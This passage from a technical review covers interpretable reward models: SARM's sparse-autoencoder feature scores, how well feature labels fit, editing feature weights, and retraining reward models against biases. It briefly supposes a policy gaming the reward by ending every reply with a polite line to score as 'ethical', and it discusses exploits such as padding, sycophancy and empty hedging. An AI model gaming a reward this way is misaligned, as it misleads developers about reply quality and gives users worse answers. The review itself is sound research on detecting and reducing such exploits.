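Training helped on every measure, but even the best explanations passed both edits less than half the time. Some failures may have occurred because the edits changed other things in the reply. Still, the wide gap between the third column and the last shows that predicting a choice is much easier than finding its cause. ARGO's 76% measures prediction on pairs the rubric's writer had not seen, and OpenAI's post reports no test that edits replies one criterion at a time.

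### A reward model that adds up features

SARM (Sparse Autoencoder-Enhanced Reward Model) computes its score from the readable part of the model, which avoids a mismatch between the description and the score. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts another network's internal activations into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, from which it can approximately reconstruct those activations. Researchers hope each number, called a feature, will correspond to a single idea.

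Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one that tested GPU kernels, trained such an autoencoder on the middle layer of Llama 3 models, using the last token of each sentence in 50 million passages. For the model with 8 billion parameters, this gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. They then discarded the layers above the middle, froze the part that computes the features, and trained the lower layers and a set of weights on 80,000 preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward is

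reward = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_Mz_M

where z is how strongly a feature is active and w is its weight. A feature labeled "calculations and programming" has a weight of +0.000801, and one labeled "harmful actions and advice" has −0.000877. If a reply activates the first at 50 and the second at 10, together they contribute 0.0401 − 0.0088, or about 0.031. The sum is exact, so there is no unexplained remainder as there is with a rubric.

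The readable last step didn't reduce accuracy. The largest SARM, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, a conventional reward model. Most of that lead comes from questions with several equally good answers, where SARM scored 79.6 and Skywork 71.7. Averaged over the other five categories, the lead is only 0.7 points, and SARM did slightly worse on factual accuracy and safety. The smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2. Replacing the trained feature layer with a random one of the same size reduced the largest model's score to 68.4, so the trained features contribute to accuracy.

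*IR³* (2026) describes a related design that keeps all the layers of a reward function and applies the autoencoder just before the final linear step. Each feature's contribution to the score is again a simple product, but the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction leaves a remainder. Training puts extra weight on reconstruction errors that would affect the reward. A developer can compute the remainder for any reply and see when the features don't account for the score.

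### How well the names fit

SARM's arithmetic is exact, but its feature names are approximate. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o passages that activated a feature and had it describe their common theme and rate the theme's consistency from 1 to 5. Some published examples fit their labels loosely. The passages for "ethical considerations," which has a positive weight, include a routine offer to answer more questions. Those for "derogatory and offensive" include advice to live frugally and move often. The same sentence about reusable code appears under both "calculations and programming" and "general advice."

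Imprecise feature names matter when a policy is trained to maximize reward. SARM scores a reply from its final token, so if a polite closing line activates the "ethical considerations" feature, a policy might earn reward for ethics by ending every reply with such a line. The SARM paper includes no policy training, so this remains a guess. It does acknowledge that the features are not guaranteed to match human concepts.

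Related work has had mixed success in finding relevant features. *SparseRM* (2025) lists the ten features most useful for judging truthfulness, and four of them directly concern whether a statement is correct. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) tried to explain an existing preference model this way but did not find all the features that affected its reward.

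A feature with a plausible name isn't necessarily one the network uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose features had to stay close to random starting values. A language model given descriptions of the features predicted when each would be active with an accuracy of 0.87 for the nearly random version and 0.90 for the ordinary one. On a test of editing a single fact inside a language model, such as the country a city is in, the nearly random version scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72. The researchers present these results as a criticism of the tests, which can't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

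They also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. The type that SARM uses did best, recovering 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. When some were much rarer than others, as in real networks, it recovered 43%, nearly all of them common ones. A reward model's response to something rare might therefore be spread across several features with unrelated labels, so a person reading them would not find it.

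### Changing what the model rewards

A readable account is more useful if a developer can change the reward by editing it. In SARM, multiplying a feature's weight w by a constant c changes the score by exactly (c − 1)wz, where z is the feature's activation, so replies where the feature is inactive are unaffected. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the feature most closely associated with safe replies. Scores for good replies to safety prompts rose, and the other scores barely changed. They report this test for only one feature and do not show whether the edited model ranked more pairs correctly.

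Changing one of SARM's weights is a linear change, and some biases may not respond to linear changes. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that five strong reward models still had biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They reduced simpler biases with a linear correction to the models' internal activations, but classed other failures as resistant to linear intervention.

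Editing an ARGO rubric does not change the reward model. To use the edit, a developer would have to either train the policy on the judge's verdicts, which brings in the judge's own weaknesses, or use what the rubric revealed to collect new data and retrain the reward model. Sodhi and colleagues say it is unclear how reliably an edited criterion would lead to the intended change in a policy. They propose testing this by editing a rubric, training a policy against the judge that uses it, and checking both the targeted behavior and any new faults.

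He and colleagues tested retraining. They used explanations of 50 of RM-Mistral-7B's choices to identify six suspicious preferences, including preferences for padding, formal wording and precise but empty statements of uncertainty. They added these features to the worse reply in human-labeled pairs and retrained three reward models to keep preferring the better one. They also retrained each model on the same amount of ordinary preference data to separate the effect of the explanations from that of extra training. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial tricks.

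| Reward model | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-V2, 1.7 billion parameters | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary data accounted for 60% to 71% of each gain. The targeted data added another 2.5 to 3 points for the two weaker models and almost nothing for Skywork. Scores on a general benchmark changed by less than 2 points. So imperfect explanations can still help developers choose useful training data, although a benchmark of known tricks can't test whether a policy would find new ones.
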